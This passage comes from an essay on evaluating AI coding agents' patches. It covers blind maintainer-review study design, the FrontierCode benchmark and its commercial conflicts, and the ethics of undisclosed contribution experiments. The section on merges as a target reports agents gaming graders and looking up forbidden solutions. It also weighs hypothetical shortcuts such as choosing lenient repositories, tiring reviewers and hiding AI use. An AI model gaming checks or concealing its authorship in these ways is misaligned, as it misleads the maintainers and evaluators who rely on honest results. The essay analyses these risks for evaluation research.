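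Separate ratings for "correct" and "wanted" matter because agents with different weaknesses can have the same merge rate. Suppose 80 of one agent's 100 patches are correct and 50 are wanted, while another agent has 50 correct and 85 wanted. If 45 of each agent's patches are both correct and wanted, and only those are merged, both agents have a merge rate of 45%, even though the first needs to choose its work better and the second needs to write better code.

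Using several reviewers helps only if they reach their verdicts independently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure that would also suit patches. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, as possibly faulty. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. They passed disagreements on for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken, so the choice of reviewer mattered even on a fairly technical question.

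### One study that combines them

Suppose 15 projects each provide three paid maintainers and 18 open issues that the project wants fixed. For every issue, an agent writes one patch and a programmer new to the project writes another, which gives 270 AI patches and 270 human ones. The maintainers work in a private copy of their project. Each maintainer reads all 36 patches for their project in waves, with the two patches for any issue in different waves.

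For every patch, two of the three maintainers are not told who wrote it. The third, chosen at random, is told truthfully whether AI or a person wrote it. This measures the effect of disclosure without telling anyone anything false. All three rate whether the patch is correct, whether they want this particular change and whether they would merge it. They then pick the main reason for their decision from a list. Those who were not told the author also guess whether AI or a person wrote the patch, which shows how well the authorship was hidden.

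Researchers re-run the code to check any claim about speed or a fixed bug. They return each refused patch to its author once, with the reviewers' comments, and report the verdicts on the two drafts separately.

Every issue so far is one the project wants fixed, so the agent never has to decide whether to act. To test that decision, the researchers could add six issues per project that the maintainers privately regard as finished, unwanted or already taken. A good contributor would leave these alone or ask about them first.

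The number of patches comes from a standard formula. To detect a difference between two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

verdicts. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 40%, n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

That assumes every verdict concerns a different patch. Two maintainers who read the same patch will often agree, so the second verdict adds less information. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.4, which is a guess, the study needs 1.4 times as many verdicts, about 539 per group. That means 270 patches per group, each read by two maintainers who don't see a label. Measuring the label's effect takes only about 230 AI patches, because each patch is compared with itself, with and without the label.

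At 20 minutes each, the 1,620 readings would take 540 hours, or 12 hours per maintainer, not counting the second drafts. The label experiment at Microsoft collected 1,788 reviews, so the scale is realistic, though each engineer there reviewed only four pieces of code.

These numbers are rough. Maintainers differ in strictness and projects differ in difficulty, which would raise the number of patches needed, while comparing patches for the same issue would lower it. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many patches. The study covers only one agent, and each additional agent would need another 270 patches. If the study ran slowly, people would have stopped using the agent by the time it finished.

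### How FrontierCode turns review into criteria

FrontierCode avoids most of that expense because maintainers set out their standards in advance. Lu and colleagues drew the maintainers from 36 open source projects and had them test their own criteria.

The maintainer who writes a task has to justify each criterion and then test the criteria for flaws. Acting as a lazy or hostile programmer, the maintainer tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. If it passes, the criteria have a gap. The maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The maintainer then writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task before it enters the benchmark.

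Ordinary tests handle whatever a program can check exactly, but they can be unfair when a task allows several designs. If the reference test calls `parse_date` and the agent named the function `read_date`, the test fails for a trivial reason. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the test to the agent's names before running it.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the October version with 45.5%, 2.7 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and 16.9 ahead of Grok 4.7. Cognition says the new version has 43% more blocking criteria, which reduce a patch's score to zero if it fails them. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the task mentions only one place. Missing the other places is close to the fault in DataFusion's subquery patches.

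Each published score is a model's result at its best setting for reasoning effort. *FrontierCode*, a commentary from The Context, notes objections that this favours lucky results and that the scores lack error bars. The bias is probably small compared with the gaps between most models. If four settings were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of two points, the best of the four would score about two points too high on average. That would be most of the 2.7-point gap between the top two models, but only a small part of the gap to the third.

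### A benchmark from a company that sells an agent

Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which models look good and in how hard the work looks. It also uses the scores in its marketing. A September post on the Devin blog promoted GPT-6.1 Sol, newly available in Devin, as having the best FrontierCode 1.1 score of any model costing under $0.30 per task.

There is no clear sign that Cognition has biased the results. SWE-2, apparently one of its own models, came third of the eight models Cognition compared on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. An outside company, Artificial Analysis, also runs the benchmark now. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes 132 private tasks with three attempts at each. Outside testing guards against favouritism in running the models, but Cognition still controls the tasks and the criteria.

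Lu and colleagues' main accuracy claim is also weaker than it looks. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer errors of both kinds, wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected. SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to beat, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and checks for leaked answers. Cognition has a good reason to keep its tasks private, which is to stop models from training on them, but this makes such an audit harder. It could give outside auditors access under a confidentiality agreement.

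### Do written criteria escape bias?

Using written criteria largely avoids provenance bias because no maintainer reads the patches, but the bias could still affect what the criteria require. The maintainers knew they were writing a test for AI, so they may have demanded more than they would of a colleague, or treated habits that annoy them in AI code as reasons to reject a patch. Researchers could check this by asking a group of maintainers to write criteria, telling half that the criteria will be used to grade patches written by people and the other half that they will be used to grade patches written by AI agents.

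One reviewer's taste is harder to remove, and the benchmark's makers don't try to remove all of it. In the Hacker News discussion *FrontierCode*, opened by streamer45, a team member wrote that maintainers created the tasks to capture their "opinion & taste", with 3,000 criteria in total, or about 20 for each of the original 150 tasks.

A maintainer's taste can greatly affect a patch's score through the choice of blockers. In the jsonschema task, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the right warnings, but some lines bypassed the new logging function. Suppose using that function carried a tenth of the weight and the patch met every other criterion. The patch would score 90% if the maintainer had treated the fault as minor, but it scores zero because the maintainer made it a blocker. Another maintainer of the same project might well have merged the patch and fixed the lines later. In the blind review of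 SWE-bench patches described earlier, maintainers refused about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

Cognition's reviewers can catch an unreasonable criterion, but they may not know the project well enough to dispute one that sounds reasonable. It would help if a second maintainer from each project marked the blockers independently, and if maintainers read a sample of passing and failing patches, with human ones mixed in, to see whether their verdicts match the scores. The Context similarly notes that the process makes subjective judgment more consistent but not objective.

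Even a perfect set of criteria would still leave out whether the project wanted the change, since the maintainer has already set the task.

### What if merges become the target?

An agent trained to get its patches merged would learn whatever works, and writing good code is only one way to do it. Rankings put a weaker form of the same pressure on the companies that make agents. FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's (2026) overall model index, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. If GPT-6 Astra gained seven points on FrontierCode alone, its index score would rise by about one point, enough to close that gap.

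| Shortcut | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader instead of solving the problem | Yes, in agents working on benchmarks |
| Tiring reviewers until they give in | Reviewers do skim long AI-written tests, but there is no evidence that agents write them for that purpose |
| Choosing lenient repositories | AI work is concentrated in some of them, but apparently because developers use it there |
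| Hiding AI use | People do it, but there is no evidence that agents have learned it from merge decisions |

The clearest examples of models trying to please the grader are in transcripts Snorkel AI (2026) published from its Senior SWE-Bench. GPT-5.5 planned to accept several names for the same settings so that "local and hidden tests" would work. A maintainer would have to support names nobody had asked for. Claude Fable 5 suspected that its task matched a real change to the photo manager Immich, and went to check whether it had network access to look up the original code.

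Agents look up the answer often enough that Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* tracks it on FrontierCode. It reports the share of attempts that score zero because a scanner and a language-model judge found that the agent had used forbidden solution material. This is mostly a problem for benchmarks, because a new issue in a live project usually has no finished solution to find.

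In a test based on live merges, an agent could also raise its merge rate by choosing lenient repositories. In the study of performance fixes, repositories with the worst record of accepting agents' work merged 33% of new fixes, and those with the best record merged 84%. An agent that divided its work equally between the two groups would have a merge rate of about 59%. If it sent nine-tenths of its work to the more lenient group, the rate would rise to about 79% without any improvement in the code.

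It is harder to detect when an agent wears reviewers down, because a tired reviewer's approval looks like any other. An agent rewarded for merges might learn that long tests discourage close reading, even if its training included nothing about reviewers' patience. It could also learn to hide AI use where maintainers close disclosed AI contributions without reading them.

Trainers could reduce the reward from these shortcuts by comparing each outcome with the repository's usual merge rate, penalising the agent for the review time it uses, and withdrawing the reward if the patch needs repair within a few months. They could also count undisclosed AI use as a failure, even when the patch is merged. But each correction gives the agent something new to exploit. A penalty for review time, for instance, could favour trivial patches. It would be safer to train on detailed ratings from consenting reviewers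 and keep live merge decisions as an occasional check.

### Testing on people who haven't agreed

Researchers get the most natural reactions from maintainers who don't know they are in an experiment. The Repairnator project did this in 2018 with a bot that watched for failed builds in open source Java projects and tried to write patches. *Repairnator Patches Programs Automatically* (Monperrus, Urli et al., 2019) explains that the researchers submitted the patches under the name of an invented human developer, Luc Esape, because they expected people to be biased against a machine. Maintainers merged five of the patches, and the researchers later revealed that Luc was a bot.

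The merges showed that a bot could write patches people would accept. They didn't measure bias, because there was no matching set of patches under the bot's own name. The disguise also caused a problem unrelated to code quality when the Eclipse Ditto project asked Luc to sign a contributor agreement, which a bot can't do. Today the same experiment would also break many projects' disclosure rules.

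In August 2020, Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send the Linux kernel a few small fixes that would have introduced vulnerabilities, to see whether maintainers would notice. They intended to point out the flaw before anyone merged a patch, and none of the deliberately flawed patches reached the kernel. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on human subjects.

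Kernel developers disagreed. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Developers then re-examined more than 400 of its earlier patches and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for bad patches.

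Repairnator's patches were at least meant to help, so they posed much less risk to users. But both projects took volunteers' time without asking and misled them about whom they were dealing with. They also damaged the trust that open source review depends on, since a maintainer who has been fooled once has reason to be more suspicious of the next stranger. Some secrecy is scientifically justified, because maintainers need to be unaware of who wrote a particular patch, but they can still be told about the study.

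The kernel's guidelines now require researchers to get explicit agreement from the developers they study. A study using a private copy of a project and paid reviewers can meet that standard, but nobody has to maintain the code they accept. A project could get closer to real decisions by volunteering its own pull request queue. Contributors would declare AI use to an automated system instead of in the pull request description. The system would show the reviewer the declaration immediately for a random half of the pull requests and, for the rest, only after the reviewer had recorded a verdict. Maintainers would see every declaration before merging, so they could still check licences and accountability.

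Everyone would know the rules in advance, no one would receive extra patches, and the maintainers could stop at any time. The experiment would still miss contributors who hide their AI use. It would also attract projects already curious about AI, so it might understate the bias at projects that would refuse to take part.
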